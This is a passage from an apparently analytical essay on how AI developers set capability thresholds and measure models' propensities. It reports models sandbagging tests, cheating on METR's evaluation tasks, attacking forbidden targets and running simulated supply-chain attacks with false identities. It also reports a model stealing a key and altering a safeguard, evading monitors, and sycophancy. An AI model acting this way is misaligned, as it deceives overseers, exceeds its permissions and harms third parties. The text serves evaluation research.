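The fourth premise is that a model unable to scheme is very unlikely to cause the catastrophes people fear from scheming. The reasoning is that if a misaligned model can't hide what it is doing, people can easily catch and correct it. Whether they can do so depends on how quickly the harm happens.

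Seeing what an agent does protects the shop only if someone can stop it in time or undo what it did. Suppose the shop's agent has instructions to repair one page of the website. It decides that the order database is causing the fault, deletes it, and says so in its report. The agent has exceeded its instructions but concealed nothing. When the owner reads the report the next morning, she can prevent a second deletion, but she is too late to stop the first, which took a few seconds.

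Google DeepMind's safety case concerns severe harm from covert behaviour, so the loss of one shop's orders doesn't refute it. The case simply doesn't cover the shop. The harder question is whether severe harm can also happen without much stealth, and Barrett and colleagues give two examples in which people caused enormous losses by accident:

- In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimates put the losses in the United Kingdom alone at $2 billion or more.
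- In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

Only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' financial definition of severe harm, a loss of more than $1 billion from one incident. The safety case relies on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. CrowdStrike is a fairly clear counterexample, even though neither company was dealing with a hostile employee. Its staff needed only the ability to send an update to millions of computers and a failure of the usual checks. An AI agent with the same access could do the same damage, by mistake or on purpose.

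Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that a model unable to scheme could still cause harm. Someone could train it to plant security flaws in code under certain conditions, even if it could never have devised the plan itself. They think a complete safety case should address such models. A developer could argue, for example, that nobody has tampered with the training data, or that its monitoring would catch the flaws.

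### How long the argument lasts

Even for covert harm, the argument will work only for a limited time. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues wrote that the most advanced models were on the verge of scheming reasoning, though in a form that people could easily oversee. They then worked through a hypothetical safety case for the kind of agent they expected by early 2026, which could do tasks that take a research engineer six to eight hours. The developer would use the agent internally to prepare training data for other models, and the risk was that it might corrupt the data for its own purposes.

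In the example, the developer first tries to argue that the agent can't scheme, but the agent does well on most tests of openly written scheming reasoning and has some ability to disguise that reasoning. The developer next tries to argue that the agent couldn't cause the harm even if it schemed, but the agent succeeds in about half of the simulated attacks when told to carry one out. The developer therefore has to rely on monitoring and human review, with evidence about the agent's alignment as additional support.

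These results are invented and serve only as a forecast. Google DeepMind's argument still held in November 2025 partly because it sets a higher bar. The example counts a model as able to scheme once it can think of scheming and carry it out in at least some settings, whereas the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro counts a model as dangerous only if it has the stealth of the most skilled humans. The higher bar also makes the argument depend more on the claim that less stealthy models can't do severe harm, a claim the CrowdStrike example undermines.

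Commercial pressure also weakens the argument. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness is useful in a product, for example when an agent notices a wrong setting and fixes it. Developers are therefore deliberately building some of the abilities whose absence is supposed to make the model safe. The reviewers want any such safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They also describe how a model that can't cause a disaster itself could make one easier for its successor by weakening the company's defences, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much.

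When the inability argument fails, the developer must rely on safeguards, evidence about the model's aims, or both. Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that evidence about aims could support a safety case but would not be enough on its own. This evidence usually comes from honeypot tests, which a model could pass while still intending harm. It might recognise the test, or think the opportunity is real but too risky to take. It might also misbehave so rarely that the testers miss it. A model that takes one opportunity in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of being caught in 1,000 honeypot tests, but it would act about 100 times in a million real opportunities.

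Tests of a model's aims are most trustworthy while the model is too weak to fake the results, but under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind doesn't need such evidence to approve a model at that stage. It needs the evidence once the model can get round basic oversight, when good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence of its aims. The company would do better to measure propensities from the beginning. Early results wouldn't prove that a later model is safe, for the reasons Cohen gives, but they would show which kinds of training make deception more or less common. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro shows that the company already pays attention to such results, although its framework doesn't make approval depend on them.

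Defenders can fairly reply that the argument was only meant to give developers more time. Google DeepMind called its levels an initial approach and said it was still researching what to do about Level 2. Balesni and colleagues expected inability arguments to become harder to make. While the argument holds, a developer can study weaker models, improve its monitoring and learn to test for misaligned aims, without having to determine each model's aims before release.

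The reply is a good defence of a temporary rule, as long as the developer uses the time to prepare for models that can scheme. Google DeepMind's record on this is mixed. It checked whether the monitoring planned for Level 1 would have readable reasoning to work with, and found that 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's chains of thought appeared comprehensible. Version 3.1 also includes a procedure for models too capable for the inability argument to apply. But for models that can undermine control even while people monitor their reasoning, the company listed only "future work" in February 2025 and again in September. By April 2026 it had removed the level covering such models from the list without putting a specific safeguard in its place.

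## How reliably can capabilities be measured?

Google DeepMind could discount Gemini 3 Pro's deception only because its tests suggested that the model lacked stealth. Every capability threshold depends on such tests. If they miss an ability, the developer leaves out necessary safeguards, and if they overstate one, the developer restricts a model that would have done little harm.

### The most a model can do

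A failed test doesn't show how much more the model could have done. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that more thorough testing can't solve this problem, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out a model's best performance.

For example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the flaws in the original run of a test on a common kind of memory flaw in software. When other researchers gave the model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A developer with a threshold of 50% would have cleared the model under the first set-up and restricted it under the second.

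Barnett and Thiergart think the measurement problem is manageable in principle for misuse. Testers can gain an advantage over attackers by retraining the model for the dangerous task or using a version without safety training. They lose this advantage if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them. If a model acts on its own, outdoing human attackers isn't enough, because the model might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out.

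More recent tests suggest that the size of the problem varies widely between subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger budgets of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Test | Usual budget per attempt | Extended budget | Average gain |
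|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

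The gains in mathematics and expert knowledge differed widely between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. The hacking result matters most for thresholds. On 71 practice break-ins, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the testers hadn't found the most that any of them could do. The testers told the models when a break-in had worked, but a real attacker can usually tell that too.

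These gains are much smaller than the jump from 5% to 71%. But McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general techniques, so specialised scaffolding might add more. They also found that newer models usually make better use of large budgets. A developer that keeps its old budget will therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last. This is a serious fault in a test meant to give early warning.

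*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a test configuration unless it states how testers elicited those capabilities. A threshold has the same defect if it doesn't specify the budget, tools and number of attempts. OpenAI's promise to test with the best available scaffolding is better than nothing, but an outsider can't check it without those details.

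### Models that don't try

A capability test works only on a model that tries to succeed, and whether it tries is a matter of propensity.

A model's score can understate its capabilities, most obviously when the model refuses to answer. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* describes how OpenAI counted the questions Astra refused as successes to get a "conservative upper bound on performance". The post suggests that this adjustment produced the few large jumps in Astra's scores on those tests. The method is suitably cautious about refusals, but it doesn't correct for poor elicitation or deliberately wrong answers.

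Sandbagging is harder to correct for because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on scheming, describes an early experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without this warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. So a model can lower its own score when it has a reason to. But the researchers supplied both the goal and the reason, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would do this unprompted.

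*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A red team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that these models still had the ability. A blue team then had to identify which models were sandbagging.

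In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but couldn't train the models. It judged only one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three honest models. In the second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it judged two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5 correct answers.

The blue team did much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for a capability threshold, which concerns what the model can do. The developer can act on the score after the extra training without knowing why the first score was low.

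Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging may be easier to remove when researchers have trained it into a model than when it arises from the model's own goals. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can write worked examples for abilities that no human has, such as finding a kind of security flaw unknown to experts.

In 2026, Ryd and colleagues tested whether weaker teachers could train a model to stop sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* reports that they first trained a sandbagging model to imitate a weak teacher's answers, then rewarded it for answers the teacher approved. This training recovered between 88% and 99% of the model's full performance in mathematics, science and programming.

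The method was much less effective when the model could tell training from deployment. With the weakest teacher, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science, according to The Decoder. A model that recognises its situation can cooperate during training and sandbag again afterwards. Evaluation awareness, the usual objection to propensity tests, therefore also weakens the best remedy for sandbagging in capability tests.

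There is little evidence that current models sandbag on their own initiative. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski et al., 2026) tested 13 open-weight models for a related behaviour, hiding their aims when they suspect that someone is watching. None did so reliably, so the researchers had to construct examples. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but it doesn't show that the most capable ones behave the same way. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that when testers pushed Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests without being caught. If Astra can do this, the accuracy of its test scores depends partly on whether it is inclined to.

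### Models that cheat

A model can also distort a test by trying too hard to pass. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

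METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

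| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The way testers score cheating can make a large difference to the result. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person a day, and the test has no tasks longer than that. The model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is shorter than a day. If the testers discard the four attempts, it has solved three out of six, or 50%, so its time horizon is exactly a day. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the time horizon must be longer than a day. The testers then have to extrapolate beyond the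 longest tasks, and the estimate can run to hundreds of hours.

Sol's skills were the same in all three calculations. The estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty because Sol often cheated, and a tendency to cheat is a propensity. If it had never cheated, the three scoring rules would have given the same estimate. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

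None of the three rules measures what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure treats Sol as unable to solve a task when it may only have found cheating easier. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do, although breaking into a test environment is itself evidence of hacking skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust.

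METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. The independent measurement had failed, so METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test results. The conclusion is plausible, but those test results came from OpenAI, the company under assessment. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

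Testers can close the loopholes they know about. But NIST warns that models may have learned to exploit loopholes during training, so testers increasingly have to look for them before they can trust a score. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says its staff have improved the automated monitors that look for both cheating and deliberate underperformance.

### From a test score to a harm

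Poor elicitation and sandbagging make a model look less capable than it is. A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is if the task is easier than causing the harm. This is a particular concern in biology. The best models outperform experts on written tests of knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, but an attacker would have to do the physical lab work by hand.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only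 the internet.

Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Participants with AI models often struggled to get accurate answers to the harder questions, and the models frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

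The models may still have helped. The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks and got further through almost every procedure. By pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the range was 0.69 to 2.35, which would put the success rate with AI models between about 5% and 16%, compared with 6.6% without them. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

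In July 2025, while the trial was under way, OpenAI took the precaution of treating its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could give novices meaningful help in causing severe harm. The trial neither confirms nor refutes that decision, because its results are compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one, and OpenAI hasn't said how large an increase in success counts as "meaningful".

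The trial does show how poorly a written test can predict the harm that a threshold is about. A developer that relies on written tests will probably add safeguards too early rather than too late, which is the better mistake when the harm is a biological attack, though it makes models less useful to legitimate biologists. But a developer cannot use the trial to show that current models are safe, because it included no models released after August 2025 and no experts, who can ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

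### When a capability test is enough

Capability tests work best for showing that an ability exists. Once testers have ruled out cheating, a clear success is a sound reason to require safeguards, whatever the model's tendencies.

Even an imprecise measurement can justify leaving safeguards out when a model is far below the threshold. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of the range is almost five times the bottom, but the model was far enough below the threshold that a moderate error wouldn't change the decision. METR could therefore still judge that it posed little risk of automating AI research or spreading on its own.

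For misuse, a model's failure on a capability test is useful evidence that it lacks the capability if the testers had better access and more resources than the likely attackers. Failure is much weaker evidence when the risk comes from a model acting on its own that is close to a threshold and can recognise a test. The developer then needs to know that the model was trying to pass, which is a question about propensity, so the capability test doesn't remove the need to assess propensity.

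METR still has a reasonable case for putting capability first. It tested Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment because it thinks the risk of catastrophic loss of control is currently limited more by what models can do than by their alignment. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve. But regulators could make capability tests considerably more reliable by requiring developers to publish the token budget, train the model on worked examples before concluding that it can't do a task, and report scores under each way of counting cheating. If those scores fall on both sides of a threshold, as Sol's might have done, the cautious course is to treat the model as having crossed it.

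## How reliably can propensities be measured?

Rule-makers accept imperfect capability tests, so propensity tests don't need to be perfect, but they do need to predict how a model will behave outside the test. Researchers now have a formal model of propensity, thousands of standard questions, and simulations in which agents do realistic work. These methods show large differences between models, but a model that looks safe in one test can look dangerous in another.

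### Too little and too much

More ability normally makes success more likely. Item response theory, a branch of statistics first developed for testing people, expresses this with a logistic curve:

*P = σ(a(θ − b))*, where *σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)*

P is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a = 1, a model two points above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and the chance approaches 100% as ability increases further.

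Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that propensities need a different curve, because a model can have too much of one as well as too little. In their example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model will take the certain $10, and a reckless one will take the 1% chance of $500.

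They therefore give each question an ideal band, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

*P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))*

θ is the strength of the propensity. The factor A scales the curve up so that a model in the middle of the band always succeeds. If r is half the width of the band, A is 1/σ(ar)². Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also replace a with a + e^(1/r) − 1, which makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, so that a model at either limit still succeeds about half the time.

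For the question about the bets, they draw a band from −3 to +1 on a scale of risk aversion. Half the width is 2, so a starting slope of 1 becomes about 1.65, and the formula gives these results:

| Risk aversion (θ) | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the best bet | 17% | 54% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% |

If the upper limit is infinite, the falling curve disappears and the ordinary capability formula remains. A one-sided curve may suit some harmful tendencies better, such as attacking other people's servers, where the desirable amount is zero. But many useful traits are best at a moderate level. A coding agent should ask permission for some commands, because asking for every one makes it almost useless and never asking makes it dangerous.

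To measure a model's propensity, testers record its answers to many questions with known bands and find the value of θ that makes those answers most likely. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did this for twelve models and four propensities, using prompts that pushed each model towards one extreme or the other. In most cases the estimates followed the prompts closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more. The models also differed without these prompts. Llama 3.2, for example, scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is close to reckless.

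The team then checked whether propensities help to predict results on six existing tests, including the LSAT and SAT. They trained one program to predict a model's successes from the abilities each question demands, and another from those abilities plus three propensities. When they left one test out of the training and predicted its results, the second program did better for 10 of the 12 models. Its average AUROC was 0.019 higher (p = 0.0068). AUROC is the chance that the program ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. For new questions from familiar tests, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

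The gain is small, but propensities have little room to affect answers to exam questions, and the gain appeared in the harder and more useful case. The programs used the propensities that each question calls for, not the θ measured for each model, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's score on one propensity test predicts its behaviour on another, which is what a safety rule would need.

### Questions and simulated work

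In October 2026, Romero and colleagues, an overlapping team, extended the method from four propensities to 28. Their battery contains 8,376 multiple-choice questions and covers traits such as cooperativeness, need for power and Machiavellianism. Experts wrote the scoring guides, and GPT-4o used them to write the questions. In one example from the guides, an AI anaesthetist must either share a patient's heart rate with an AI surgeon or keep its system independent and let the patient die.

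A second language model, GPT-5.1, then judged the right band for each question without seeing the intended one. Its band matched the intended one exactly on 30.5% of the questions and was within one level at both ends on 83.2%. Exact agreement ranged from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy. These results apply only to the questions, since the team hasn't used the battery to measure any AI system. They are weak evidence that the questions are right, because two language models working from the same guide can share a mistake.

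The battery gives laboratories a common scale, which they have lacked. But models respond to it by picking an answer, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's objection to questionnaires applies to it. It also has no scale for exceeding permissions, the tendency that matters most in an agent with access to important systems.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) had already tested models in conditions closer to real work. Its 5,874 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). Models choose between safe and dangerous tools, and the testers add pressure, for example by making resources scarce. Under pressure, models frequently chose the dangerous tools. The tools are simulated, so a model can choose a dangerous action that it couldn't carry out unaided. This separates inclination from ability better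 than most tests do, and it works on models far below any capability threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of two models in simulated office software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%. When OpenAI added its standard policy on when an agent must ask for approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. A propensity score therefore describes a model together with its instructions, and a developer can improve the score by changing either.

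### Two tests of Sol and Astra

Two tests from September 2026 ranked the same two models in opposite orders. Both gave a model a very difficult hacking task and recorded whether it attacked something outside the task. Both ran without the safeguards that normally block such attacks.

OpenAI built its honeypot test from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag hacking benchmark. The testers planted a second flag in the systems surrounding the task, for example in an internal registry of software packages with a security flaw. Stealing it took about as much work as solving some of the easier ExploitGym problems. The testers didn't tell the models that the registry was off limits, because OpenAI expects a well-behaved model to know. Sol's attack rate is 55.4% in the system card, slightly below the 56% that OpenAI first gave. Astra, which never attacked the planted targets, found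 the legitimate flag in 1.3% of runs.

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a different temptation with 100 simulated scenarios, each run five times. A model typically began with a summary of many failed attempts to solve a hacking task, then found what looked like accidental internet access. Its instructions listed certain local networks as in scope and didn't mention the internet. AISI had already seen real misbehaviour in its own testing, during an exercise that it says covered 122 runs by seven models.

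In a supply-chain attack, an attacker hides malicious code in software that the victim uses. In a typical attack, Astra noticed that the target ran a piece of open-source software, wrote malicious code, created a false identity on GitHub, and asked the project's maintainer to accept the code under a misleading description. It sometimes made harmless contributions first. The attacks took place in a simulation, so they harmed nobody. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports attack rates of 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

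| | OpenAI's honeypot test | The institute's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | Services planted around the task | An open-source project on a simulated internet |
| What counts | A substantial attack on a planted service | An attempt to deliver malicious code |
| Steps needed | About as hard as an easier hacking problem | A long sequence, often including a false identity |
| Instructions | No explicit ban | Local networks listed as in scope, internet not mentioned |
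| Who supplies the tool responses | A benchmark environment | Another language model |
| Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The institute had chosen ten of its 100 scenarios because they elicited the behavior from Astra most often in early trials. But those ten could add at most 10 percentage points to Astra's rate, and the gap is about 23 points, so this selection can't explain the ranking.

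Astra's training might explain part of it. OpenAI says it didn't build honeypots like these into the training, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned not to tamper with the test's infrastructure, but not that this applies to strangers' software too.

Sol might also have scored lower partly because it lacked the ability to get through the attack. A supply-chain attack has many steps, and models often ran out of time while trying to create an account. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a separate exercise in which Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. If ability explains much of the gap, the institute's 6.3% understates how often Sol would attack if it had Astra's skills.

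The models also handled uncertainty about their instructions differently. In the ten most tempting scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, while Sol never asked. Astra always received the same automatic reply, which said to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic.

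Small changes in wording also mattered a great deal. Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios, Astra's complete attacks then fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%), which is still a bad result given the explicit instruction.

Suppose a standard let a model attempt unauthorised attacks in no more than 10% of test runs. Astra would pass only in OpenAI's test, and Sol only in the institute's simulation. A developer that could choose the test could therefore get either model to pass. If the standard required both tests and counted the worse result, both models would fail.

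The reversal shows that "the propensity to attack forbidden targets" is too broad to have one value. It doesn't show that propensities are unmeasurable, because each test found a large and clear difference. A pass mark is meaningful only if the standard also specifies the kind of target, the instructions, the tools and what counts as an attempt. Capability thresholds have the same problem when they leave out the budget and the scaffolding, though evaluators can at least combine a model's best results across tests of ability. For propensities, the worst result matters most, and nobody knows in advance which test will produce it.

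### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness could have affected the two results in opposite directions. A model has a reason to behave well if it suspects a honeypot, but it may treat an attack on an open-source project as harmless if it believes the project is fake.

Astra often discussed whether the institute's simulation was real, and sometimes gave its doubts as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues think this may have contributed to its higher attack rate. But Astra also attacked targets that it had described as probably real. In one case it called a file's digital fingerprint fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, but the fingerprint had 64. Its doubts may therefore have been an excuse rather than the cause. Souly and colleagues also say that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not anything was real.

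Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for signs of it. The rate depends heavily on the test:

| Test, as reported by OpenAI | Model | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's deception and sabotage tests, very high effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| The same, very high effort | Astra | 41.1% |
| The same, maximum effort | Astra | 50.6% |
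| Simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work | Sol | 2.8% |
| The same simulation | Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding work, by several models | Various | 0.76% |

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because its tests had shown high rates of test awareness and it had only three days. OpenAI's internal simulation is more convincing. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had both Astra and Sol produce the next turn. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned a test. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage in the simulation.

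Awareness that a model doesn't state might still affect its behavior. Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does, and OpenAI found that telling it about a monitor could make it write less. The institute's tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks about the simulation because Astra reasons in a different style from earlier models. The rates in the table are therefore better read as minimums.

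### Three divided by the number of runs

Even if a model never recognises a test, a clean record proves less than it seems to. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of no failures in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the highest p still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Testers find it by setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for p, which gives roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

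| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The 20,000 runs correspond to a real test, in which Apollo had models label data for simulated research on the welfare of AI systems. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained that false data would harm the systems being studied, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. This is an excellent record, but it is still consistent with a rate of about 1 in 6,700, or 150 falsifications in a million runs. It also applies only to runs with that explanation. Without the explanation, the rate of 17 in 10,000 would produce about 1,700 falsifications in a million runs.

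In OpenAI's internal simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or about 630 per million tasks. For example, it took a secret key to read Slack messages and changed a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. Neither model received the highest flag, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the same 3/n rule, such actions could still occur about 55 times in a million such tasks, even if the monitor never misses a case.

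The runs also have to be independent and typical of real use, and they rarely are. The institute's 500 runs, for example, repeat 100 scenarios five times each. If a model had behaved perfectly in all of them, the simple calculation would give an upper limit of 0.6%. But if the scenario almost entirely determines what the model does, the repeats add little information, however many there are, and the limit is closer to 3%.

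Evaluation awareness further reduces the effective sample. If a model recognised half of 20,000 tests and would have behaved well in those whatever its propensities, only the other 10,000 runs are informative, so the upper limit doubles to 0.03%.

For ordinary failures, such as an agent occasionally deleting the wrong file, developers can enlarge the sample by monitoring the model after release, when it may do millions of tasks. For a harm that would be unacceptable even once, testers would need an impractical number of runs without a failure, so a cautious rule also has to rely on capability, affordances or other safeguards.

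### What is still unmeasurable

Some propensities remain unmeasured mainly because few people have tried. The EU Code lists collusion between AI systems, for example, but OpenAI was still developing its tests for unwanted communication between agents when it released Astra. In one test, an agent doing a browsing task could find a message board with instructions to misbehave. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had also seen agents working for the same user contact one another but had not yet measured how often, although nothing about this behaviour makes it impossible to count.

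Testers have counted instances of other propensities, but the counts don't carry over to new settings. Sol and Astra are the clearest case. Averages can hide a reversal even within one test. In the internal coding simulation, Astra received fewer flags overall but more for searching for passwords and other credentials. Testers can reduce this problem by using more varied scenarios and comparing their predictions with what models do after release. Souly and colleagues had the advantage of copying a known type of incident, but they warn that they tested only one kind of misbehaviour and almost certainly missed others.

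Propensities come closest to being unmeasurable when a model recognises tests and deliberately behaves well in them. Cohen makes this argument about capable planners, and running the same test more times wouldn't answer it. Astra has some of the necessary skills. It underperformed undetected when told to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI didn't find that Astra does this on its own initiative, but a behavioural test would be a poor way to find out. The company is investigating methods that examine a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning.

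Cohen's argument doesn't apply to simpler tendencies, such as how often an ordinary coding agent deletes data without asking. For those, a standard could state the test conditions and the number of runs.

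## What harm do models below the thresholds cause?

A harmful tendency can escape a rule based on capability thresholds in three ways:

- **The model is too weak.** It reaches no threshold in its developer's tests, or its training took too little computation to trigger the EU's presumption of high-impact capabilities.
- **Nobody tracks the harm.** A chatbot that flatters people into bad decisions belongs to none of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement), however capable it is.
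- **The harm is too small.** OpenAI draws the line at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI agent that breaks into one hospital's computers and closes it for a week has carried out a cyberattack, which is a tracked category, but the damage is far below that line.

### A more agreeable ChatGPT

In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT fell outside the capability thresholds in all three ways. OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework, published that month, that even without any safeguards, its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Ten days later, the company finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. It was noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

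According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favor sycophancy because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

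The update went through OpenAI's usual checks:

| Check | What it covers | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on use by OpenAI's experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests that can block a launch | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No test tracked sycophancy |
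| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

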